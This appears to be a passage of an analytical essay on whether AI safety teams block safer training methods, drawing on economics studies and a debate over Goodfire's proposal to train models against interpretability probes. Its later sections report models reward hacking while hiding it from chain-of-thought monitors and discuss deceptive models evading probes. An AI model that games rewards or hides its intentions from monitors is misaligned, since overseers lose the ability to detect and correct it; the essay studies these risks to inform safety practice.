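The best evidence that employees do this comes from a much simpler industry, football making in the Pakistani city of Sialkot, where firms produce about 30 million balls a year. Workers called cutters use a metal die, which works like a large pastry cutter, to press pentagons and hexagons out of sheets of artificial leather. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues invented a die that fits more pentagons onto each sheet, and ran a randomised trial to see how it would spread (*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, 2017).

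According to a 2014 draft by Atkin and colleagues, the new die cut total costs by about 1 percent in an industry where profit margins averaged 8 percent. In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 firms chosen at random. They gave another 18 firms its value in cash, $300, and gave 79 firms nothing. They expected rapid adoption and planned to study how the die spread between firms. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 firms had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. One firm that had received nothing had also adopted it and had bought 32 dies.

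When the researchers asked the other firms that had received the die why they weren't using it, they most often answered that their cutters were unwilling. More than 90 percent of firms paid cutters by the piece. The new die slowed the cutters down, at least while they were learning to use it, so they would lose pay while the owner kept the savings on leather. At several firms, the researchers heard that workers had misinformed the owner about the die's benefits. The firm that bought 32 dies paid its cutters a monthly salary plus a bonus.

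In September 2013 the researchers ran a second trial with the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. They reminded 16 owners of its benefits and offered another demonstration. They gave the other 15 the same reminder and explained that the workers' incentives might be the problem. They also offered to pay one cutter $150 and one printer $120 at each of these 15 firms, roughly a month's wage each, if the workers showed the owner within a month that they could use the die.

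Each group had 13 firms that hadn't yet adopted the die. In the group with the bonus, eight firms accepted the offer and five went on to adopt the die, while no firm in the other group adopted it. According to J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary by a research network that specialises in randomised trials, the offer raised the probability of adoption by 27 to 32 percentage points.

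The trial was small. If the offer had made no difference and five of the 26 firms were going to adopt anyway, all five would have been in the bonus group about one time in fifty. At least four of the five would have been there about one time in six, so the evidence would have been much weaker if just one adopter had been in the other group. The trial also combined the money with an explanation to the owner, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Eight of the 13 firms in the bonus group still didn't adopt, which suggests that the cutters' pay wasn't the only obstacle.

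Still, a simple subsidy doesn't easily explain the result. The one-time bonuses totaled $270, while Atkin and colleagues estimated that the die would save the average firm about $1,740 a month. An owner who believed that estimate would have paid the bonuses without any help. The researchers suggest that owners either hadn't thought of changing how they paid their workers or expected it to be too much trouble for a die they weren't sure about.

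The trial shows that employees without a veto can delay a change that would benefit their firm. It also provides some evidence, mostly anecdotal, that they do this by misleading the owner. That mechanism applies well to an AI developer, where executives also depend on staff to tell them whether a method works. Misleading executives should be even easier, because none of them can check a safety method as quickly as an owner in Sialkot could have counted the pentagons from one sheet of leather.

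The cutters' motive applies less well to safety teams. The cutters feared losing pay rather than their positions, so their resistance was not an example of the political replacement effect. AI developers generally pay researchers salaries, just as the most enthusiastic adopter in Sialkot paid its cutters. The cutters also had no reason to care about wasted leather, whereas people usually join a safety team because they care about safety.

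### Methods that nobody proposes

A team can also miss a better method because it has stopped paying attention to outsiders. *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (Katz and Allen, 1982) examines 50 project groups at the research and development site of a large American company. The term refers to a stable group's tendency to believe that it has a monopoly on knowledge in its field and so to reject outside ideas. Performance rose with members' average time together up to about a year and a half, then levelled off, and had clearly declined by five years. Members of longer-standing groups also talked less to one another and to outsiders who might have given them new ideas.

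The study compared groups at a single company, so something other than age may explain the decline. If Katz and Allen are right about the cause, though, the older groups were overconfident and weren't protecting themselves. A safety team that turned down data filtering out of overconfidence wouldn't be blocking it, because the team wouldn't believe that filtering was better. Teams as short-lived as OpenAI's Superalignment team may also not last long enough for the pattern to appear.

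Outsiders may also keep their ideas to themselves when an eminent person dominates a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened after 452 leading life scientists died while still active in research, at an average age of 61. They used an algorithm that groups papers by topic to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared them with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

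After a star's death, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by about 21 percent relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent, and the increase grew over time. After five years it offset the collaborators' decline. Among the non-collaborators' papers, the number in the most-cited 1 percent of all biomedical papers rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the least-cited quarter hardly changed.

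Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its central topics but mostly didn't build on the star's papers, and Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that they overturned the field's accepted views. They made ordinary advances in a settled science, and most safety training probably improves the same way.

The stars don't seem to have kept outsiders out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a famous scientist was enough to deter outsiders. In support, they found that papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13 percent after the deaths of the more-cited half of the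 stars, and by about 4 percent, which could be chance, after the deaths of the rest.

A star's collaborators may have exercised some control after the star's death. Among the more-cited stars, the number of papers by outsiders rose by about 14 percent in subfields where few or none of the star's collaborators had sat on funding panels, and didn't rise measurably where more of them had. But the second group was small, and the researchers describe these comparisons as correlations, since subfields with well-placed collaborators may differ in other ways.

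Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences organised differently, such as particle physics, where expensive equipment concentrates the work in a few large teams. Training frontier AI models is more like particle physics in this respect than like a medical school with many small laboratories. A researcher with a new idea for training a frontier model needs the company's chips, whereas an outsider in biology can apply for a grant and start work.

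The finding that direct control mattered little applies poorly to AI developers, because few of the biologists held posts that let them turn rivals away, while the inventor of a safety method may well manage the team that reviews alternatives to it. The finding about deterrence seems more likely to apply. A junior researcher who thinks filtering would beat human feedback may not want to say so if the head of safety became known for work on human feedback, especially if that person helps decide promotions.

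In such a case the head of safety might have done nothing wrong and might even have welcomed the proposal. This wouldn't count as blocking, but the company would still go without the method, and there would be no rejected proposal to find. Deterrence also makes it harder to tell why a new training method appears only after a change of safety leader. The old leader might have blocked the alternatives, or people might have been too intimidated to suggest any.

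## How a company differs from a state

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the ruler has no superior, loses everything on leaving power and cares only about income. A safety team has managers, and its members can find other jobs and usually care about safety for its own sake. These differences mostly weaken the team's incentive to block a better method, though some can also strengthen it, chiefly by making the team harder to replace.

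### Orders and dismissals

An executive who believes a new method is safer can order the team to use it, give the work to another team, or dismiss people who obstruct it. A team that expects this has little to gain by objecting. Executives can also lower γ, the erosion factor, by announcing before any test that the current team will run whichever method wins.

But an executive's order doesn't ensure that a method is carried out well. Someone still has to decide how strict a filter should be and what to do when it removes useful chemistry. A team that dislikes the method can make these choices carelessly without disobeying anyone, and the executive may then conclude that the method doesn't work.

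Dismissing people is also expensive when their skills are scarce. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, writes that competition for talent has pushed pay for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars and given them enormous leverage over their employers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. This leverage has limits, however, since OpenAI has fired staff.

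In the model, a team with scarce skills has a higher μ, the incumbency advantage, because the company loses more by replacing it. This can give the team a reason to block a new method. If the method brings a 10 percent gain and γ is 2, a team at μ = 0.1 adopts it, while a team at μ = 0.2 blocks it. Curi's examples concern politics, though, and researchers may have less leverage in a dispute over training, because executives can probably find equally qualified colleagues who disagree with the team.

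### Severance and promises

A fallen ruler cannot enforce a promise of compensation, but an employee can enforce a severance contract in court. The table shows how much of its position's value a team must keep after removal to prefer adopting the new method, again with a 10 percent gain and γ at 2.

| Incumbency advantage μ | Share needed if the company pays after any removal | Share needed if it pays only when the team had adopted the method |
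|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 percent | 10 percent |
| 0.25 | 50 percent | 30 percent |
| 0.3 | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| 0.4 | 10 percent | 10 percent |

Tying the payment to adoption makes it cheaper at the lower values of μ, because a team that declines and loses its position anyway gets nothing. From μ = 0.3 upwards, a team that declines is certain to keep its position, so the condition doesn't change the cost.

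However, the condition gives the team a reason to recommend any new method, including a worse one. Milgrom's work on employment contracts suggests that companies may rarely offer such terms.

Money also can't replace everything a team loses. Suppose half of a position's value to its holder is influence over a dangerous technology. Even full pay for life would preserve only 50 percent of the value, and a team at μ = 0.3 needs 60 percent. Some safety staff probably value influence this highly. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why he joined Anthropic to help design the document that guides its models' behaviour. He thinks the technology such companies are building has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. Someone with that belief may refuse any sum to give up their say in how the company trains its models.

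A company could offer a displaced team computing power for other research, which would preserve some of the team's influence. But executives may want the chips back when a product needs them, and a researcher would probably find it hard to enforce an internal budget in court. OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team, for example, lapsed when the company dissolved the team. Executives still have some reason to keep such promises, because their remaining researchers will notice if they don't.

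### Jobs elsewhere

Jan Leike, a former member of OpenAI's disbanded safety team, now leads safety research at Anthropic, according to American Bazaar. Chang (2026) reports in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that several other former OpenAI employees have moved there. Such moves can happen very quickly. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) that Lilian Weng announced her departure from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab on 27 July. Two days later, news emerged that she had joined OpenAI to lead research on AI that improves itself.

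The model predicts that people will never block an improvement if an outside job is worth as much as their current position. Losing the position would leave them no worse off, and they would benefit from the improvement if they stayed. This makes the political replacement effect much less likely among well-known researchers than among monarchs.

Being able to leave offers less protection to people whose skills depend on the old method. A manager of human raters could move to a competitor that still uses human feedback, but not if the whole industry has switched to filtering. The ability to leave also raises μ, since executives hesitate to upset someone who might resign. A higher μ is fairly harmless when the person has an equally good offer elsewhere. The greater danger comes from people who are hard for their company to replace but could not earn as much elsewhere, such as an engineer who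 has spent years on one developer's internal reward models.

### Caring about safety

Some researchers have given up positions and money because of their concerns. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, before any shares had vested (become the employee's property), which takes six months. Coxon still held shares in a previous employer, OpenAI, which made the sacrifice easier. Mrinank Sharma, who had co-written the papers on constitutional classifiers and data filtering, left Anthropic in February 2026. In a resignation letter quoted by VKTR, Sharma described repeatedly seeing "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

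Employees can also show independence from their leadership without resigning. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that OpenAI employees sided with a direct competitor over their own leadership in their political donations. Donating doesn't require giving up a job, so it is weaker evidence of independence than resigning.

The resignations are good evidence that some people care more about safety than about their positions. But those people have left, and the ones who remain may value their positions more. New recruits may also have different motives. According to 新智元, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned staff that more and more people are joining for the money rather than the mission. He was talking about the whole company, so this may not be true of the safety teams.

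Sincere concern about safety can also keep out a better method. A team that sees its own method as the main protection against disaster will demand very strong evidence before replacing it, and may never be satisfied. Carlsmith worries about a related problem, that working inside an AI company can distort people's views because they absorb the opinions of those around them. A team that has persuaded itself in this way isn't deliberately blocking a better method, but its models are no safer than if it were.

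### Owning shares

Shares give a researcher a stake in the company that can outlast the job, but their effect on any one decision is small. If a researcher owns $10 million of shares and a safer method raises the company's value by 0.1 percent, the researcher gains $10,000, which is unlikely to outweigh the loss of a team.

Vested shares weaken the fear of removal, but unvested shares strengthen it because an employee usually forfeits them on leaving. Many of the most sought-after researchers have favourable vesting schedules, as Curi notes, so they probably have less to fear than junior colleagues.

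Shares can also turn a team against safety measures for reasons unrelated to its position. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a forum post, points out that nearly all staff at AI companies, including those who judge whether a model is safe to release, receive much of their pay in shares. Raising the alarm could therefore cost the evaluators a lot of money. Among training methods, the direction of the bias depends on the method. A shareholder has reason to welcome a cheap filter that customers never notice, but may dislike a method that makes the assistant less flattering and less popular.

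The post proposes paying these evaluators in cash, which would remove the financial conflict. However, a warning from a shareholder is in one way more convincing, because it goes against the shareholder's interest. Cash pay also would not address the fear of losing a team or a say in releases.

Banking regulators dealt with a similar problem after the financial crisis. The Financial Stability Forum's *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009) called for banks to pay risk-control staff independently of the business those staff oversee. The Forum, a group of financial authorities, doubted that banks would change their pay voluntarily, because banks compete for the same people. If only one AI developer replaced shares with cash, it might likewise lose its evaluators to companies still offering shares.

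### Rivals, regulators and public incidents

In the model, innovation helps protect a ruler against invasion. An AI developer instead faces competitors that could take its customers. Customers can compare price, speed and ability fairly easily, but they can hardly compare how two companies trained their AI models to be safe. Competition therefore rewards a safer method mainly when it is also cheaper or makes the product better.

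If an outside threat makes rulers more open to innovation, it may do so only for innovations that help against it. Acemoglu and Robinson don't draw this conclusion, but they provide a historical parallel when they quote the historian Clive Trebilcock, who wrote that the Prussian state was attracted only to industry with "military utility".

Suppose in the model that the safer method doesn't help against competitors, so the company has an 80 percent chance of surviving competition with either method. At μ = 0.2, adopting is then worth 0.77 × 0.80 and declining 0.80 × 0.80, so the team still blocks. If the safer method also delays the product, competition can create opposition where there was none. At μ = 0.1, adopting is worth 0.66 without competition and declining 0.60. But if the delay cuts the company's chance of survival from 80 to 70 percent, adopting is worth 0.46 and declining 0.48.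 Rejecting the method because the delay makes the company less likely to survive doesn't count as blocking.

Coxon said that OpenAI and Anthropic care more about beating each other than about safety (PBS, 2026). He told Axios that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners", but that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so his claim is a forecast based on incentives. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki also sees a danger in racing to build self-improving models, and favours binding rules that could slow every company (Fortune, 2026).

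Regulators can make companies compete on safety, but mostly on the parts of it that regulators can check. Curi reports that OpenAI recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. Curi's sources say companies now try to shape rules in their favour instead of simply resisting them. Audits could weaken a safety team's ability to block safer training methods, because executives would no longer depend on that team for all their information. Fortune reports that OpenAI and Anthropic must disclose their risks to investors before selling shares to the public. However, disclosing a risk doesn't require a company to choose the training method that reduces it most. A law that named an approved method could even entrench the team that runs it.

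A public incident can push the team more directly towards a safer method if people trace the failure to the current one. The team is then easier to replace if it keeps the current method, which lowers γ. At μ = 0.2, a fall in γ from 2 to 1.8 is enough for the team to adopt the alternative. But executives under public pressure want a fix within days, and changing what a model learned in pretraining can take months. They may well order more training with the existing method, aimed at that particular failure.

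### Changing who runs and tests a method

The simplest remedy is to let the current safety team run the new method, which removes most of its reason to block it. But the inventor may then get little for it, and if a company always does this, researchers elsewhere in the company have less reason to suggest new methods. The existing team may also be bad at the new work. A joint team would share the credit, though its members could still fight over who leads it.

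A company could also pay the team a bonus for testing the new method fairly, whatever the result, using a design both sides had accepted beforehand. Atkin and colleagues offered a month's wages in Sialkot for a successful demonstration, but requiring success would make less sense at an AI developer, where nobody yet knows whether the method works at full scale. A month's salary would be a weak incentive for someone who might lose a team, and the chips for a large test could cost far more than the bonus.

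A team can influence even an agreed test, for example by tuning its own method carefully and the rival method badly. Research on psychotherapy gives some idea of how large such a bias might be. In *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015) examined 240 trials, comparing those whose authors had a stake in the therapy, for instance because they had developed it, with those whose authors had none.

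The odds ratio, which measures how much a therapy improves the odds of a good outcome, was 1.31 times as high when the authors had a stake. A therapy that doubled those odds in independent trials would appear to multiply them by about 2.6 in trials whose authors had a stake. The odds ratio was 2.39 times as high when an author had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists. This case is the closest to a safety team testing a method it invented and runs, but the estimate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.99).

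Supporters of a therapy may also get better results because they deliver it better. Dragioti and colleagues found no measurable difference where researchers had checked that therapists delivered the treatment as intended. In *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues (2025) re-examined 50 studies that compared humanistic therapies with other kinds. Researchers' preferences had a significant effect on only two of five outcomes, and the team concluded that the evidence showed no clear influence.

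This evidence is mixed, but it justifies having someone other than the method's owner score the results of an important test. The new method's inventor shouldn't score them either, because inventors have the opposite bias. The supporters of each method could still set up their own, so that neither is carelessly tuned. An outside evaluator may need months to learn how the company trains its models, and will need access to secrets it would rather not share. A separate team inside the company is quicker, but it answers to the same executives and may compete for the same chips.

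Companies can also reduce how much a team loses when its method is replaced. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute to James Madison the idea that politics works better when less depends on holding power. A developer could choose release committee members for their general judgement, so that nobody loses a seat because a method becomes obsolete. But it shouldn't reduce the benefits of a safety position too far. The Financial Stability Forum warned that risk-control staff may lose authority if their pay is too low, and a safety team with no standing would have trouble stopping a dangerous release.

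### Why half measures can backfire

A company might try to reassure a nervous safety team by making its position more secure, perhaps with a long-term budget, or it might set up a second safety team to compete with the first. Either measure can make blocking more likely if it is only partial.

In the worked example, incumbents block when μ is between about 0.17 and 0.41. Raising a team's μ from 0.1 to 0.3 leads it to block, because it now has a position worth defending that it could lose if the method changes. Creating a rival that lowers a secure team's μ from 0.45 to 0.3 also leads the team to block, because it had little to fear from a new method before and now has a good reason to oppose one.

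Extra security backfires in the model because much of it depends on keeping the old method. Each 0.1 added to μ raises the average cost of replacing the team by 0.1 if it adopts the new method and by 0.2 if it declines. A company can avoid this by guaranteeing the team's position only if it adopts the new method. At μ = 0.2, that guarantee would need to raise the team's chance of staying by 3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a guarantee that applied whatever the team decided. As with conditional severance, however, the team could earn the guarantee by recommending a worse method, so executives would need an independent test first.

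Competition prevents blocking only if executives can recognise a better method. When they depend on the incumbent team for that information, competition works only if the rival is almost as good as the incumbent. A second safety team would therefore help most if executives gave it enough computing power to check the first team's results. That computing power would have to be taken from other work, and the two teams would probably spend some of their time fighting over it.

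## Telling self-protection from a sound objection

A team that runs human-feedback training might reject data filtering because researchers have tested it mainly on small models and because users can paste the filtered-out material back into a conversation. Both points are true, but a team afraid of losing its staff and chips to the people who run the filter would raise them just as a careful team would.

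An executive learns very little about a safety team's motives when the team rejects a new training method. To use invented numbers, suppose one safety team in five would put its position ahead of safety, and that such a team would reject 90 percent of the methods that threaten its position. Suppose a careful team would reject 60 percent of the same methods, because most new ideas don't work. After a rejection, the chance that the team is protecting itself rises from 20 percent to 27 percent.

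To learn more, the executive has to look for behaviour that is common among self-protecting teams and rare among careful ones. Suppose that, among teams that reject a method, six in ten self-protecting teams also refuse a free trial of it, but only one in ten careful teams do. A team that refuses the trial is then 69 percent likely to be protecting itself. The refusal is strong grounds for suspicion, but an executive who acted on it would wrong a careful team nearly one time in three.

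### Questions for a team that objects

A team with a sound objection can usually say what will go wrong and how to detect it. It might predict, for instance, that a filtered model will explain how to culture a pathogen once someone gives it the right paper. If the team only calls the method immature, the executive has nothing to check. A correct prediction doesn't reveal the team's motive, though, because a self-interested team also has reason to look for real faults. An honest team may also fear something that nobody can measure yet. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, has unusually strong control over what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the relevant benchmark didn't exist. Anyone who had worried about this beforehand would have had no measurement to cite.

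It also helps to ask whether the same objection would have ruled out the team's own method. If the team adopted human feedback on the strength of small experiments, it can't fairly demand full-scale proof that filtering works. Unequal standards are sometimes right, though, because the current method has a record, good or bad, and because a change that the company can't undo deserves more scrutiny than one it can.

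A team's willingness to run a trial is more revealing, because a self-protecting team has more to fear from a good result. But a careful team may refuse a trial because it thinks the chips would do more good elsewhere, and a self-protecting team can agree to a trial that it expects the method to fail. For example, filtering seems to work better in larger models, so a self-protecting team could fairly safely accept a test on a tiny one.

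The executive can then ask people who would keep their jobs whatever the company decided, such as academics. If they object too, self-interest is a less likely explanation for the team's view. But people who know enough to judge usually have some stake of their own. Some may also have got their opinion from the team, so a letter with a hundred signatures may represent only two or three independent judgements.

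Finally, a team's response to results is an unreliable sign of self-protection. A team that answers every favourable experiment with a demand for another may just be careful, since one small experiment shouldn't change its view much, and a self-protecting team may concede once it has lost the argument. The executive will learn more by having the team write down in advance which result would change its mind.

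### Goodfire's proposal

Many safety researchers oppose training methods that use interpretability tools as a training signal. These tools read a model's internal workings. The simplest is a probe, a small program that learns to recognise from a network's internal activity whether, for example, the model is making something up. Researchers mostly use these tools to examine models, and critics fear that a model trained against them will learn to hide what they detect.

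Early in 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire proposed using them to control what a model learns from each example, an approach it calls intentional design. According to Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, developers currently work by guess and check. They train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again, hoping their tests catch everything that matters. The data always contain unintended lessons, and large networks learn those too.

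Goodfire gives the example of a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. An ordinary training step teaches the model to do both. Goodfire's tools split the step into labelled parts, so an engineer could keep the arithmetic and discard the pirate talk. In time, a language model with a written constitution might choose which parts to keep for every example. If this worked, a developer could stop a bad trait while the model was learning it, instead of finding it later in a test.

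Goodfire admits that the obvious way of doing this fails. When engineers delete the pirate part of each update, the model learns another way to represent pirate speech, because training on the data still rewards it. Goodfire says it has other methods of changing the updates, and that in its experiments so far the model hasn't learned a way around them. It calls the principle "not fighting backprop". Backprop is short for backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight.

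Goodfire's main evidence comes from an experiment on hallucination, in which a model states things it has made up. Its researchers used a probe to provide the reward in reinforcement learning, and ran the probe on a copy of the model whose weights stayed fixed. Hallucinations fell, and the method kept working over billions of tokens of training. The probe could also still detect hallucinations inside the trained model, which surprised the researchers.

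This result counts against the view that any probe soon stops working once engineers train with it. But the frozen copy makes the experiment a mild test of the critics' concern. The copy processes the trained model's text, and the probe that sets the reward is applied only to the copy. The trained model therefore can't improve its score by rearranging its own internal activity. This is sensible engineering, but it leaves open what happens when the reward depends directly on that activity.

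Hallucination may also be an easy case. A model can often stop making things up without losing much reward, by saying that it doesn't know. A model that has learned to cheat on its tasks would lose the reward it gets from cheating if it stopped, so training would favor evading the probe much more strongly.

### Why the critics want to keep the tools for testing

If a model learns to hide its bad behaviour from ordinary tests, a developer can still examine its written reasoning, and then its internals. Critics of Goodfire want developers to keep at least one of these out of training so that it can serve as an independent check.

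Suppose 10 out of 100 training runs produce a deceptive model. A probe catches nine of the ten and never flags an honest model. The developer can use the probe to audit finished models and discard those it flags, or it can penalise whatever the probe detects during training. Penalising would make half of the models the probe would have caught honest, while the other half would learn to avoid it. The developer may also have a second tool that catches nine in ten deceptive models, even if they have learned to avoid the probe.

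| How the developer uses the tools | Share of released models that are deceptive |
|---|---|
| Neither tool | 10 percent |
| Probe for auditing | 1.1 percent |
| Probe in training | 5.5 percent |
| Probe in training, second tool for auditing | 0.6 percent |
| Both tools for auditing | 0.1 percent |

Training against the probe produces fewer deceptive models than doing nothing, but the probe then misses every one that remains. Training beats auditing with the same probe only if fewer than about one in ninety of the models the probe would have caught learn to hide. On these assumptions the critics' case is very strong, but it depends on the developer discarding models that fail the audit. If a company had spent heavily on a model and released it despite a warning, the chance that the model was deceptive would be 10 percent with auditing and 5.5 percent with training.

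There are good reasons to expect some hiding. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) considers an AI agent that earns a reward for finishing its task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule earns 2 extra points and the penalty is 10, the agent scores higher on average by breaking it whenever the monitor catches fewer than one violation in five. Training can raise the agent's score by making it obey or by making it harder to catch. Baum concludes that more training can therefore make a model less safe, and that a better monitor doesn't solve the underlying problem. This argument is about incentives, so it doesn't show how easily a model learns to evade a particular probe.

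In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another's written reasoning on programming tasks. This could detect reward hacking far better than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs. But when they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained heavily on it, the model kept hacking and its written reasoning no longer revealed the intent to do so.

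Goodfire proposes using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run at every step, while a single examination before release can use slower, more thorough ones. The table's fourth row shows how well this could work if training didn't make the second tool less reliable. Goodfire concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent things, which limits how independent they can be. It also says that all the solutions are still hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used them in a frontier training run.

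In an online discussion of the essay, one critic said that picking out parts of an update is safe only if engineers can interpret all the parts correctly, because otherwise the pressure goes into whatever they don't understand. Another said the idea reminded them of a clever design for a perpetual motion machine. A more sympathetic participant thought some versions might work and cited human compassion as a precedent. People feel compassion for a friend they only believe is suffering, so the brain's reward system apparently responds to thoughts as well as events. Yet people don't usually learn to think their way out of compassion as they age.

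### Neel Nanda's defence and the replies

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has worked on such methods and defended research into them on the forum LessWrong. Some critics call training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Nanda finds the label odd because several safety groups already study the technique. Developers need ways to specify good behaviour in strange situations, and some things may be easier to specify in terms of the model's internals, such as whether it behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

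Nanda also accuses the critics of a double standard. All training optimises an imperfect proxy for what the developer wants. By convention, researchers accept training on a model's behaviour and object to training on its written reasoning, but Nanda sees no principled reason to object to training on its internals. Whether researchers should object depends on facts that nobody has established.

One commenter pointed out that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's reasoning and internals, but one who trains on the internals may have nothing left to check. The critics therefore have a reason to hold the two kinds of training to different standards, and doing so isn't in itself a sign of bad faith.

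Nanda replied that training could make internals harder to read without making them unreadable, because a more complex probe might still work after training defeats a simple one. Nanda also doubted that interpretability was much of a safeguard to begin with, since no lie detector yet deserved trust and Anthropic had only recently begun to mention such tools in its published model assessments. The critics do look a little inconsistent here in wanting proof that training on internals is harmless when the independent check they hope to preserve is also unproven.

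The two sides also disagreed about methods. Nanda worried most about retraining a probe every hundred steps or so, because this pressures the model to become unreadable by any probe. A frozen probe seems safer, since researchers may be able to train a new one afterwards. Nanda was also less worried about using a probe's output as a reward than about backpropagating through it. A critic guessed the opposite, that rewards would teach the model to evade many probes at once, while backpropagation would teach it to evade only the probe in use. Experiments could settle this, and someone with a closed mind would have had little reason to make a guess that an experiment could refute.

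Much of the remaining argument was about what AI companies would do. Nanda expected them not to use model internals in frontier training for now, because changing their software would be painful. A commenter thought the changes would take a few days. Nanda then conceded that the changes were probably feasible, because a reward model is much like a probe on a network's last layer, and added that developers have used reward models without any obvious disaster for interpretability.

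Another commenter feared that companies had the burden of proof backwards. He or she said they use any helpful technique until someone proves that it teaches models to hide things, and that OpenAI needed a whole paper to prove this for written reasoning. Nanda thought that a research trainee could probably run the equivalent experiment on models' internals. It would be harder to show that the damaged tools had been worth protecting.

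### What Google's accident shows

A small training run at Google provides further evidence about written reasoning, because the model came to talk less about reward hacking while doing more of it. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

Google reported that signs of hacking rose 26 percent and that the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the first figure means 26 percent more hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end. Those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a 61 percent drop in them while the model was cheating more.

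By the same arithmetic, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, though apparently in fewer or different words, so its reasoning hadn't become useless. The effect may also be smaller at other companies, since Cheng notes that even Google's weaker models control their reasoning better than OpenAI's do.

Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The accident supports that policy well, because it fits what Baker and colleagues found at another company and shows that the problem can arise even when nobody intended to train on the reasoning.

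The accident is only an analogy for internals. A model can easily hide cheating from its written reasoning, because it can leave out a sentence and still cheat in the same way. Its internal activity, however, produces the behavior. A model that cheats by overwriting a test must somehow represent the fact that it can overwrite the test, and removing that representation might also remove the cheating. This gives Goodfire some grounds for hope.

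But a network can represent the same information in many ways, and a model might switch to one that the probe doesn't recognise. Google's staff could read the reasoning, compare it with the solutions and see the gap. Nobody can read a network's internal activity so directly, so a similar change there might go unnoticed for much longer.

Accidents could also undermine Goodfire's plan to reserve some tools for testing, because the developer has to keep those tools out of training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed about 8 percent of its Claude Mythos model's chains of thought, or written reasoning, to the system that calculated rewards. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had already affected Opus 4.6. A company that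 repeatedly makes this kind of error might also let its reserved tools into training by accident.

### Who stands to gain

Goodfire has an obvious interest in the outcome because it exists to develop and apply interpretability, and intentional design would turn interpretability from an auditing tool into part of how companies build models. One critic on LessWrong couldn't see what besides helping to train frontier models would earn the more than $1.2 billion in future profits that investors expected. Nanda doubted that this was the main plan, pointing to Goodfire's clients in science. Goodfire says it isn't trying to build a general superintelligence and wants alignment methods that can keep up with the companies that are.

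None of this makes Goodfire's experiments wrong, but it means someone else should repeat them before a developer relies on them. Likewise, someone outside a safety team should score that team's method.

Nanda's interests are mixed. Goodfire thanks Nanda for comments on its essay, and interpretability researchers like Nanda benefit if their field finds a new use. But Nanda doubts that existing tools are good enough to serve as an independent check. The doubt is more credible because interpretability researchers have no professional reason to express it.

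Some of the critics work on monitoring and would lose part of their subject if models became unreadable, but many others have much less at stake. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose subtitle calls the monitoring of written reasoning a "fragile opportunity", has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its other co-authors include staff of the British government's AI Security Institute and the independent evaluator METR, as well as Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. A wish to protect one team's position can't easily explain why such a broad group shares this concern.

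That paper is about written reasoning, and its authors might disagree about internals. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, extends the objection to internals. Its post on Anthropic's errors warns that training against either written reasoning or interpretability tools makes a model substantially harder to monitor. Redwood is also holding Anthropic, an established developer, to the standard that others apply to Goodfire, which one wouldn't expect if the objection were merely a way to keep a newcomer out.

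### A sound objection, up to a point

The critics are right to oppose training frontier models on the tools that developers need for checking them. They predict that this training will make the tools less reliable, and researchers at two companies have now seen that happen with written reasoning. Many people who share the critics' concern also have no position to protect. Goodfire's hallucination result should make the critics somewhat less confident that the same will happen with a model's internals, but it shouldn't persuade them to take the risk with a frontier model, and Goodfire doesn't ask them to.

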